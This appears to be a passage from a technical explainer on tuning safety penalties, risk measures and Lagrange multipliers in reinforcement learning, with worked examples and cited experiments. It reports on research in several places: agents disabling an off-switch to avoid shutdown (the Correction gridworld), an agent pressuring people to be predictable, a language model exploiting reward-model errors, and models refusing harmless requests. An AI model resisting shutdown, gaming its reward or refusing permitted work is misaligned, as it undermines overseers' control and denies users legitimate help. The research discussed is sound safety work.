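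The table shows how much an agent gains or loses by trying blind instead of staying when there is a 10% chance of the trap, measured in each objective's own score.

| Objective | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +8 | +80 | +800 |
| One-off penalty of 1,000 | −92 | −20 | +700 |
| Penalty of 10 per step in the trap | −2 | −20 | −200 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | +7.6 | +44 | −2,800 |
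| CVaR, α = 0.25 | +2 | +20 | +200 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −10 | −100 | −1,000 |

The agent with the one-off penalty is cautious on tasks of 100 steps and bold on tasks of 1,000 steps, while the agent with the variance penalty shows the opposite pattern.

Majumdar and Pavone judge such risk measures by six conditions. One is that a robot with lower costs in every outcome must count as less risky. CVaR meets all six conditions, while mean-variance meets only one. Banking regulators similarly moved to CVaR in 2014, when the Basel Committee's guidelines on market risk adopted it in place of value at risk, the quantity behind a chance constraint. However, the six conditions apply to a single judgement of risk, and an agent with a long horizon makes many such judgements.

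### Plans that the agent later abandons

A variant of the two-jobs example adds one event. Before the agent reaches its choice, there is a 10% chance of a power cut that wipes out all its pay. There are 100 steps, and α is 0.25.

At the start, the agent compares plans by the average of their worst quarter of outcomes. For a plan to stay in the safe job, that quarter consists of 10 percentage points at 0 and 15 at 100, which average 60. A plan to take the new job has a 19% chance of ending at 0, from the power cut or the trap, and its worst quarter averages 48, so the agent plans to stay. Now suppose that the power holds. When the agent has to choose, staying is worth 100 and the worst quarter of the new job averages 120. The agent drops its plan and takes the new job, even though the plan already allowed for the power holding.

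*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes how a decision-maker who applies a fixed risk measure to all remaining costs can judge one prospect less risky than another today, then judge it riskier tomorrow, whatever happens in between. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares this inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, the habit of overvaluing the present that leads people to break their resolutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives a two-period example in which the seller of an option plans its hedging with CVaR, later departs from the plan, and turns out to have underestimated the capital it needed by 6%.

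Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, compare three ways to use CVaR over many steps. The fixed method applies the same α at each step and produces the reversal above. Under the precommitted method, the agent evaluates choices from the starting point, so it must adjust α as events unfold. Once the power has held, only 15 of the remaining 90 percentage points of probability belong to the original worst quarter, so α drops to one sixth. At that level the new job is worth 80, and the agent stays as planned. Good luck has made the agent more cautious. Gagne and Dayan call this the inverse of a "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risks with their winnings.

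In the nested method, the agent works backwards from the last step. It computes the CVaR of that step, adds the result to the reward of the step before, takes the CVaR of the sum, and so on to the start. In the example, the agent consistently plans to take the new job and then takes it, but its total pay in the worst quarter of outcomes averages 48 instead of 60.

Nesting also compounds caution over a long horizon. Gagne and Dayan use a chain of steps that each bring +1 with a probability of 90% and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the nested method counts every step as −1, so ten steps are worth −10 and each further step lowers the value. When the same CVaR is applied once to the total, ten steps are worth about +4.3, because ten unlucky steps in a row hardly ever happen, and adding steps raises the value.

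In a second problem, an agent receives a single reward at the end of a chain and has a 5% chance of dying at each step. This is equivalent to discounting with γ = 0.95. With nested CVaR, Gagne and Dayan show, the effective discount factor becomes

γ′ = 1 − (1 − γ)/α

provided that α is greater than 1 − γ. At α = 0.1 the factor falls from 0.95 to 0.5, and the horizon, by the 1% cut-off, from 90 steps to 7. Here the safety term does not compete with long-run value so much as shorten the future that the agent plans for.

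The three methods produced different routes in a simulated gridworld with a lava pit between start and goal. The nested agent went straight up to the far edge before crossing. The precommitted agent passed closer to the pit early on and kept further away later. The fixed agent was less conservative than the nested one and did not become more careful towards the end.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting, but concede that a CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR is hard to interpret. The precommitted form is closer to what a designer wants if they care about total harm over a mission and can rely on the agent to keep updating α. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that even a consistent way of ranking prospects guarantees a consistent policy only when the best policy is unique, since an agent can otherwise switch between equally good plans. The methods do not conflict for the plain mean or the absolute worst case,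 because a mean of means is the overall mean and the worst of the worst cases is the overall worst. Planning for the worst world-model applies the worst-case approach to hypotheses instead of outcomes.

### Harm compared with another action

All the measures so far depend only on how likely each total is, not on who gets which outcome. Suppose half of all patients would score 1 on a drug and 10 after surgery, and the other half the reverse. The two treatments have identical distributions, so they are equally risky by every measure above. Yet moving everybody from the drug to surgery would leave half the patients worse off.

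Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a safety term from this comparison. For an action a, a reference action a′ and a situation x, they define the harm rate as

HR(x; a, a′) = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

where Y(a) is the outcome that a person would have under action a. The agent then maximises the discounted sum of Y − β · HR, so β is the weight. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which measures how much worse off people are, not just how many.

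One example has four patients and two time steps. Surgery for everyone at both steps gives a total outcome of 30 and harms an average of half the patients per step. Surgery for everyone at the first step and medication at the second gives 29 and harms an average of a quarter, so giving up one point of outcome halves the harm rate.

The results on HIV treatment are less dramatic but show the same pattern. Li and colleagues used data on 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. The policy learned without regard to harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. These fell to 5.32 and 0.122 with β = 3, and to 5.10 and 0.065 with β = 7. The treatments recorded in the data did worse than all three policies, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383. Raising β to 3 therefore lowered the outcome considerably, while raising it from 3 to 7 reduced harm further with a much smaller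 loss in outcome.

These figures depend on how strongly Li and colleagues assume Y(a) and Y(a′) are correlated. No data can check that assumption, because a patient receives one treatment at a time and nobody observes both outcomes. They therefore vary the correlation. At β = 5, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the estimated harm rate from 0.081 to 0.113. The estimates also come from reweighting recorded treatments, not from applying the new policy to anyone.

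For long horizons, the more serious problem is that Y is the outcome of the current step alone. In the two-jobs example, with the safe job as the reference, a bad new job counts as harm in its first step because it gives 0 points instead of 1. After that the agent is trapped and gets 0 whatever it does, so no available action would be better and the measured harm is zero from then on. The total penalty is therefore a single 0.1β, which at β = 1,000 gives the same 0.8N − 100 as the one-off penalty. If the bad job gave 2 points in its first step and trapped the agent only afterwards, the harm rate would be zero throughout. Comparing whole futures instead of single steps would fix this, but the designer would then have to estimate what would have happened to each person over years under the other course of action.

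### What a penalty on uncertainty encourages

A penalty on the spread of outcomes affects which gambles an agent chooses and also gives it a reason to make the world easier to predict. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, considers an agent that runs a car factory and incurs a penalty when the standard deviation it expects in car production is too high. This penalty rewards the agent for gathering information and discourages investments that raise average production but make actual production very erratic.

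The two-jobs example shows the first effect. The total reward has a standard deviation of 0.6N if the agent tries the new job blind and 0.3N if it tests first. If the designer subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, trying blind is worth 1.2N and testing first is worth 1.6N − 5. The agent then tests first when N is at least 13, whereas without the subtraction it does so only when N exceeds 50.

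Holtman also observes that people are a source of uncertainty, which gives the agent an unwelcome incentive to press anyone who affects its work to become more predictable. The agent can test whether a job is good, but measurement can't remove the variation in what a crowd of workers decides to do tomorrow. It can reduce that variation only by changing what the workers do, for example by fixing their routes or locking the doors that they use irregularly.

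Holtman does not consider all such pressure sinister. Road engineers use signs and markings to make drivers predictable, and most people are glad of it. He worries that the agent could apply more pressure than is compatible with human freedom or dignity. To contain this, he relies on a separate mechanism. People can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal, and a correction to the reward makes the agent indifferent to how they use the terminal. The agent then pressures people to be predictable in everything except their use of the terminal, which they can use to reduce the penalty.

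## How is a fixed weight chosen, and when is no weight good?

The delayed-correction game gives a formula for the weight, p/(1 − p), but designers can use it only if they can estimate p and list the goals that may turn out to be right. Most designers instead try several values and watch what the agent does. Each trial can require retraining the agent from scratch, and testing a weight that is too small can cause real damage.

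### Lowering the weight from above

One cautious method is to begin with a weight that is certainly too large. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a powerful AI with the objective

U = u − μR

where u measures success at a task such as filtering spam, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ is the weight. The baseline for R is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the AI cannot make up for a huge impact with an even larger success.

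The designers start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it little by little until the AI takes some action that increases u.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. Nobody knows the right value of μ, so nobody knows how small the steps should be. The designers could take a million steps while the AI stays idle, then skip the whole safe range with the next step and land in the dangerous one.

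There may also be no safe range for μ. If the AI does anything noticeable, people may report and argue about it, which could affect economic policy or later AI development. An AI that can predict such consequences has to count them as impact. Every useful action then has a large R, and a μ low enough to allow one of them may also allow far worse actions.

This second problem comes from R, so smaller steps do not help with it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the effects that people want, which are easier to define than all the effects they fear. In one of their examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI evaluates its own impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it gave. Both can therefore give the right coordinate and still count as having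 low impact. A simpler version exempts the content of a message the AI sends, but then nothing in the objective makes the message itself safe.

### A jump with nothing in between

The jump from idle to dangerous does not require a powerful AI. Suppose an agent has three policies. The idle one brings no reward and no harm, the careful one brings 3 units of reward and 4 of harm, and the fast one brings 10 of each. The table gives each policy's score, which is its reward minus λ times its harm.

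| Policy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | −0.6 | −1 | −1.4 | −5 |
| Fast | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

The careful policy never scores highest. The agent chooses the fast policy at every λ below 1 and stays idle at every λ above 1, so a designer who starts with λ above 1 and lowers it gets the most harmful policy as soon as the agent does anything.

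A graph with harm on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis shows why. The careful policy lies below the straight line joining the idle and fast policies. Maximising reward minus λ times harm is like lowering a ruler of slope λ onto the graph and choosing the first point it touches. Whatever the slope, the ruler touches the idle or fast policy before it reaches the careful one.

If the careful policy earned 5 units, it would lie above the line, and the agent would choose it at any λ between 0.83 and 1.25. If it earned 4.1 units, the range would narrow to 0.983 to 1.025. A designer who started at λ = 100 and cut the weight by 10% each time would then see an idle agent at the first 44 settings, down to λ = 1.08, and a fast agent at the next setting, λ = 0.97.

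A cap on expected harm does not fix this, because the agent can randomize between policies. A cap of 5 rules out the fast policy and allows the careful one, which averages 3 units of reward and 4 of harm. But like the earlier rule about toppled shelves, it also allows a coin toss between fast and idle, which averages 5 units of reward and 5 of harm and so earns more than the careful policy. Lowering the cap to 4 doesn't help, because an agent that goes fast 40% of the time and idles otherwise still averages 4 units of reward.

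This is not a problem when the harm is broken crates, because only the total over many runs matters. If a single run with 10 units of harm is unacceptable, the designer should limit the harm in each run rather than the average. A cap of 5 excludes the coin toss and leaves the careful policy as the best one allowed.

A penalty can have the same effect if it applies only to the harm above 5 in each run. The idle policy then scores 0, the careful one 3 and the fast one 10 − 5λ, so the agent is careful at every λ above 1.4. This range has no upper limit, so a designer can start with a very large weight and keep it. But the designer has to know that 5 is the right threshold, and the agent has to keep track of the harm it has already done.

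### Tasks that no fixed weighting solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights yield the best policy. An agent monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

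Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, the agent gains nothing by visiting the second region. If the weights are equal and below 1, it does best by returning to the base every second step, which leaves only half its time for the two regions instead of the required two thirds. If they are equal and above 1, it does best by never returning to the base, so it stays in one region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy ties, as in Szepesvári's example with the left-hand and right-hand states.

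Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar failure that involves no chance. A dial that turns from 0 to 90 degrees illustrates it. The loss, which the designer wants to keep low, is the cosine of the angle, and the harm is the sine. If harm may not exceed one half, the best setting is 30 degrees, with a loss of 0.87. Ramirez and colleagues prove that minimising the loss plus c times the harm never gives this setting. If c is below 1, the answer is 90 degrees, where harm is greatest, and if c is above 1, the answer is 0 degrees, where there is no harm. As with the three policies, the choice flips at exactly 1.

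Choosing between 0 and 90 degrees by coin toss would give an average loss of 0.5 and an average harm of 0.5, which is better than 30 degrees. But an engineer who trains one neural network and installs it in a product usually has to choose one setting of the dial.

Fixed weights work better in convex problems, where blending two solutions gives a result at least as good as the average of the two. In these problems, the best permitted solution also minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weight. Ramirez and colleagues point out that deep learning problems are rarely convex. A designer also can't easily check whether the trade-off curve is non-convex near the limit, because drawing that part of the curve requires solving the constrained problem first.

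Finding a good weight takes work even where one exists. In one example, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find the weight that would leave a network with half its parameters: two to find weights on either side of the target and five to close in on it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that tuning weights can be as hard as the learning problem, even for an expert, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the value the final policy achieves.

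Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on grounds of accountability. If a company promises that its language model gives no unsafe answers and later relaxes the limit to a few, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty weight may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences and object only when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their preferred methods include adjusting the weight during training.

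### Attainable utility preservation

Armstrong and Levinstein's impact measure compares whole worlds, which no agent can do in practice. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a measure that an agent can compute, the AUP penalty from the delayed-correction experiment, and tested a range of weights for it.

The designer gives the agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. For each auxiliary goal, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the long-run value it could get for that goal by taking action a in state s and pursuing the goal as well as possible from then on. The baseline action ∅ is doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing:

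Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The size of this sum depends on how many auxiliary goals there are and how much they pay. The agent therefore divides it by a scale, which is the total it could attain after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

It then maximises the long-run sum of

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

For example, suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 40 and 60 points if the agent does nothing now. Pushing a crate into a corner leaves the first at 40 and reduces the second to 30. The penalty is 30 and the scale is 100, so at λ = 0.67 the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 points. An action that raised the first goal's value from 40 to 70 would reduce the reward by the same amount.

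Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, even though people rarely mind if an agent becomes more capable of doing what they want. They do so because an agent that is about to be shut down can attain nothing, so avoiding shutdown increases its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding from the people who want to correct it.

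The baseline also matters. An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then dispose of the vase to return the world to the baseline. AUP instead compares acting with doing nothing at each step, so it counts the rescue once and not again while the vase stays whole.

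### The weight in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In Options the agent should avoid trapping a crate, and in Damage it should avoid bumping into a person. Both side effects also appear in the later delayed-correction experiment. In Correction the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch, which it should leave alone. In Offset it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back, and in Interference it should not block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters deducted 2 points, but the agent never saw this deduction.

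The standard set had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The planning agents had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. They used λ = 0.67, except for relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach, which used λ = 0.2. The version of AUP without planning learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes.

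| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, baseline of never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
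| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues varied the weight, λ, for the version without planning. In the Options gridworld, small values of λ made the penalty too weak to prevent the side effect. When λ was above 1, the agent never completed its task in any gridworld that had a goal to reach.

The second result follows from the scaling. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing for any auxiliary goal, so every Qᵢ for that action is zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and their ratio is 1. The agent therefore gets 1 − λ for finishing, which is negative when λ exceeds 1, while doing nothing incurs no penalty.

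This gives AUP an advantage over Armstrong and Levinstein's dial, because a designer knows roughly where to start. Turner and colleagues suggest that one can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of using an agent that is not conservative enough. But the ceiling is 1 because the goal's reward is 1 point and the episode ends there, not because of how dangerous the task is. If the goal gave 10 points, the ceiling would be 10.

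A range of weights that works in one task can fail in another. In Correction, AUP without planning left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, presumably because disabling the switch no longer gained the agent anything worthwhile. A designer using this version therefore needs a weight below 1 for the agent to do any work in Options, but above 1 to keep it correctable in Correction.

The cause is that the penalty compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it makes the goal worth 249. The difference is only 1 point, although the real choice is between staying on and being off. The planning version compares what would follow each choice if the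 agent then did nothing for several steps, by which time it would be off unless it had disabled the switch. This makes the penalty large, so λ = 0.67 is enough for all five gridworlds.

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five random ones were enough to discourage the side effect. They argue that if the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals to get one that worked. The success of so few suggests that many goals depend on the same abilities. A gridworld favours this result, though, because it has few states, and a random goal puts some value on every position that a trapped crate can no longer reach. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals with some relevance to the task, such as handling vases or cleaning, when the agent sees only part of its world.

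The discount factor also affected the results. When it was low, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so just moving brought a large penalty. Performance in Options was best at a discount factor of about 0.996 and declined as the factor approached 1, where the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

### Sweeps in harder environments

SafeLife is a set of larger gridworld puzzles based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports sweeps of the penalty weight on three SafeLife tasks, and none of the sweeps produced a satisfactory weight.

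In the first task, agents had to build new patterns without disturbing existing ones. They could get fairly high reward or few side effects but not both, and every agent in the sweep scored below zero overall, which is worse than doing nothing. In the second task, agents had to remove patterns. The exact weight made little difference as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly. Side effects decreased only after performance was lost, and then dropped to almost nothing. In the third task, agents had to reach an exit and could go through robust yellow patterns or fragile green ones. Larger weights reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any weight.

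The second task is a problem for a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it. If raising the weight stops useful work before it stops side effects, then a designer lowering it will see damage before any useful work.

An agent that maximised V − λC exactly could not behave this way. If extra reward does not justify the extra harm at a low weight, it does not justify it at a higher one, so raising λ can never increase the harm. Such an agent would also never give up reward without reducing harm. If the score counts the same side effects that the agents were penalised for in training, a range of weights over which safety and performance both get worse as λ rises means that the agents had not found the best policy for their weight. The results of the sweep therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the task, and better training could make more weights useful than these agents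 showed.

*ROSARL* approaches the problem from the opposite direction and calculates the smallest penalty that is sure to be enough. It deals with tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. The reward for an unsafe ending should be below

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the diameter, the longest time that any policy takes on average to reach an ending. C is the controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as chance takes over. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a diameter of 2 steps, the penalty has to exceed 2 if C is 1, and 200 if C is 0.01.

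*ROSARL* proves that with any larger penalty, the best policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the task's other rewards are. It also states that with any smaller penalty the best policy is unsafe, which is too strong if taken literally, because an agent whose safe exit is closer than the hazard may need no penalty at all. The formula is better read as the penalty needed for a guarantee that covers every task in the environment.

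Since an agent rarely knows D or C, the practical algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. The experimenters compared this with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a gridworld with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty was a good compromise. The agent learned a larger penalty when random moves were more frequent.

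In a simulated robot task that ended at the first collision, the method failed far less often than three standard algorithms, two of which used explicit limits on cost, but it earned lower returns. *ROSARL* acknowledges that the agents are very risk-averse, and that the method covers only harms that end the task and treats them all as equally bad.

Language model training can use a different kind of safety term, a penalty for uncertainty about the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then scores the language model's answers during training. The language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, raising its score while its answers get worse. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single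 number. They measure an answer's uncertainty by how far its range overlaps with those of other answers, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), and subtract λ times this uncertainty from the reward.

One experiment compared penalty weights of 0, 10 and 50 on a language model with 3 billion parameters. At 0, which removes the penalty, performance was roughly the same as with a standard reward model. At 50, the language model failed to explore and did not learn a stable strategy. It did best at 10, where its answers kept improving for 960 training steps and won up to 54.7% of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers, as judged by a smaller model. With the standard reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps.

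Caution about the reward model did not make the language model more cautious towards users. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the model trained with the standard reward refused harmless requests, and the model trained with the penalty answered them. The study tested only three weights, so the best value could lie anywhere between 0 and 50. A weight of 10 means a deduction of at most 10 points on this reward model's scale.

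### Does a tuned weight carry over?

A more recent sweep, in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used finer steps and a fixed rule for choosing the weight. The paper studies agents that adapt to new tasks from the experience in their input, without further training. The experimenters tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000. They chose the weight that led to the fewest violations of the safety limit among those that did not clearly reduce the return below its level at λ = 0.

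The rule gave a weight of 0.3 in DarkRoom, a gridworld, and 1 in PointGoal, a navigation task for a simple simulated robot. In CarGoal, much the same task with a car-like robot, none of the weights tried passed, so the experimenters used 0.3, whose return came closest. A weight below 0.3, the smallest they tried, might have passed. Still, changing the robot was enough to make the best weight from PointGoal fail in CarGoal.

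The three policies show how sensitive the choice can be to a change in one reward. Suppose the careful policy earns 5 units, so that λ = 1 selects it, and a designer tunes the weight to 1 and then moves the agent to a second site, where the only difference is that the fast policy earns 12 units instead of 10. Fast now scores 2 and careful scores 1, so the agent switches to the fast policy, and its harm rises from 4 units to 10. With a limit of 5 units of harm per run, the agent would have kept the careful policy at both sites.

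Whether the switch is a mistake depends on what the designer meant by λ. If each unit of harm is as bad as losing one unit of reward, the fast policy is the right choice at the second site, and the designer should keep the weight unchanged. A company that pays the same amount for every broken shelf is in this position. But if the designer chose λ = 1 only because it happened to keep harm below 5, the choice depended on the first site's rewards as much as on anyone's view of harm. That designer should keep the limit of 5 at the new site and search again for a weight that meets it. Ramirez and colleagues likewise argue that limits transfer more naturally between tasks than weights do.

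## Can training find the weight by itself?

A designer who has a safety limit in mind but doesn't know what weight to use can let the training program find the weight. The program raises the weight when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent stays below. A weight set this way is a Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation".

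### The update rule

With d for the budget, the constrained problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d) ]

For each λ, the agent searches for the policy with the highest score in the brackets. The program searches for the λ that minimizes this highest score. If a policy exceeds the budget, a higher λ lowers its score, so the program raises λ.

The idle policy produces no reward and no harm, the fast policy produces 10 units of each, and the harm budget is 5. At λ = 0.5, the fast policy is best, with a score of 10 − 0.5 · 5 = 7.5. At λ = 2, the idle policy is best, with a score of 10, because the formula adds 2 points for each unit of unused budget. The best score is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 5. This is also the highest average reward that any mixture of the two policies can earn within the budget.

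The program approaches this λ in steps. After each round of training it measures the cost of the current policy and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

where η is the step size, or learning rate, of the multiplier. Suppose that η is 0.06 and λ starts at 0. The agent goes fast and exceeds the budget by 5 units, so λ rises by 0.3 a round, to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. At 1.2 the agent prefers to stay idle. Harm is now 5 units below the budget, so λ drops back to 0.9 and the agent goes fast again. From then on λ alternates between 0.9 and 1.2, and the policy alternates between fast and idle.

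Harm averages 5 units over these alternating rounds, which meets the budget, but it is 10 in half of them. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets either a robot that does nothing or one that causes twice the permitted harm. The careful policy, which causes 4 units of harm, never appears because no value of λ makes it the best choice.

A smaller step size does not fix this. Each unit of excess harm raises λ by η, so λ can climb from 0 to 1 only after 1/η units of excess harm. At η = 0.06, the agent goes fast for four rounds before it first stays idle, and causes 20 units more harm than the budget allows. At η = 0.006, it goes fast for 34 rounds and exceeds the budget by 170 units, and after that the policy alternates as before. Starting at λ = 2 with the original step size causes the opposite mistake, and the agent needlessly stays idle for the first four rounds.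 OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that a large starting value or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can let it break the limit.

Unlike a fixed weight, a budget keeps its meaning when the scale of the rewards changes. If the designer doubles every reward, the limit stays at 5 units and the multiplier rises to about 2. The multiplier takes longer to rise, with seven fast rounds at the start instead of four.

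### Damping the swings

Real policies are neural networks that change a little with each update instead of jumping between idle and fast, and the multiplier λ reacts to these changes late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the delay to the update rule. Apart from the floor at 0, the rule sets λ by adding up all past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. The sum keeps growing as long as harm is above the budget, even if harm is already falling fast. λ therefore peaks about a quarter of a cycle after harm does, and pushes harm well below the budget. In one of the paper's simulated robot tasks, harm and λ swung like this throughout training.

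Together, the policy and the multiplier follow the equation of a mass on a spring, with friction that comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. There is no friction when the reward and the cost both change linearly, as they do when an agent varies its mix of idle and fast.

Stooke and colleagues add friction with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. In the form that later experiments used, the multiplier is

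λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · sum of past excesses + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The middle term is the plain update. The first term responds immediately to the current excess, and the last raises λ as soon as cost starts to climb, even if the cost is still within the budget. The designer chooses the three coefficients.

An example with invented numbers shows what the proportional term does. Suppose an agent shifts gradually between idle and fast, so that after each update of λ its harm changes by 10 · (1 − λ) units but stays between 0 and 10. The budget is 5, K_I is 0.1, K_D is 0, and the integral term starts at 1. The table gives the harm in each round.

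| K_P | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain update) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The plain update repeats the same six-round cycle forever. With K_P = 0.1, λ rises to 1.6 instead of 1.3 when harm first exceeds the budget, and harm settles at the budget by the third round. Doubling K_P to 0.2 makes the swings larger than they were under the plain update.

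Stooke and colleagues reported the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and less sensitivity to the settings. Later experiments have been less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after extensive tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on a task with several budgets, each with its own multiplier acting on the same policy. Only a narrow range of coefficients, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the extra terms are meant to reduce overshoot but give the designer more numbers to tune.

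### How well do multipliers keep to the budget?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the plain update, PID and a fixed weight on eight simulated robot tasks. In four tasks a robot moves around and handles objects while avoiding hazards, and in the other four it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. To find the fixed weights, they first trained agents at 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and read off the value at which cost met the limit. They then trained each method ten times in each of 16 settings (eight tasks with two cost limits each). The table gives counts of their results.

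| Method | Settings with average cost over the limit | Largest overshoot | Settings with the best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 4 | 11% | 7 |
| PID | 7 | 175% | 6 |
| Fixed weight | 7 | 27% | 2 |

In the remaining setting, all three methods exceeded the limit. The plain update did better than its reputation suggests, and three of its four overshoots were 7% or less. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID coefficients, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, so their results don't show how well PID works in general. The fixed weights were also at a disadvantage because they came from smoothed curves through noisy results, and the smoothing sometimes misplaced them.

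The average cost can be within the limit even when some runs are far above it. For one of the running robots, with a limit of 25, PID had an average cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3 across the ten runs. Costs cannot be negative, so at least one run must have had a cost of more than twice the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

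A stricter limit may not be enough when training is unstable. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents that control simulated machines and choose how long to wait between control signals. With a multiplier and a violation budget of 1%, the best saved version of a pendulum controller still had a violation rate of 8%. The final version's rate was 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so some runs violated the constraint nearly all the time and others hardly ever. For a quadrotor, the rate was 35% in the best version and 59% in the final one. Another agent in the study had no violations by construction, because a safety mechanism overrode its dangerous choices.

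The multiplier λ does not always swing. In *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), which trains a system for matching passengers with drivers, it started near zero, rose while the service was too poor, and then stayed in a narrow band. Each update could change λ only slightly, and according to the paper, too large a step size may bring the oscillation back.

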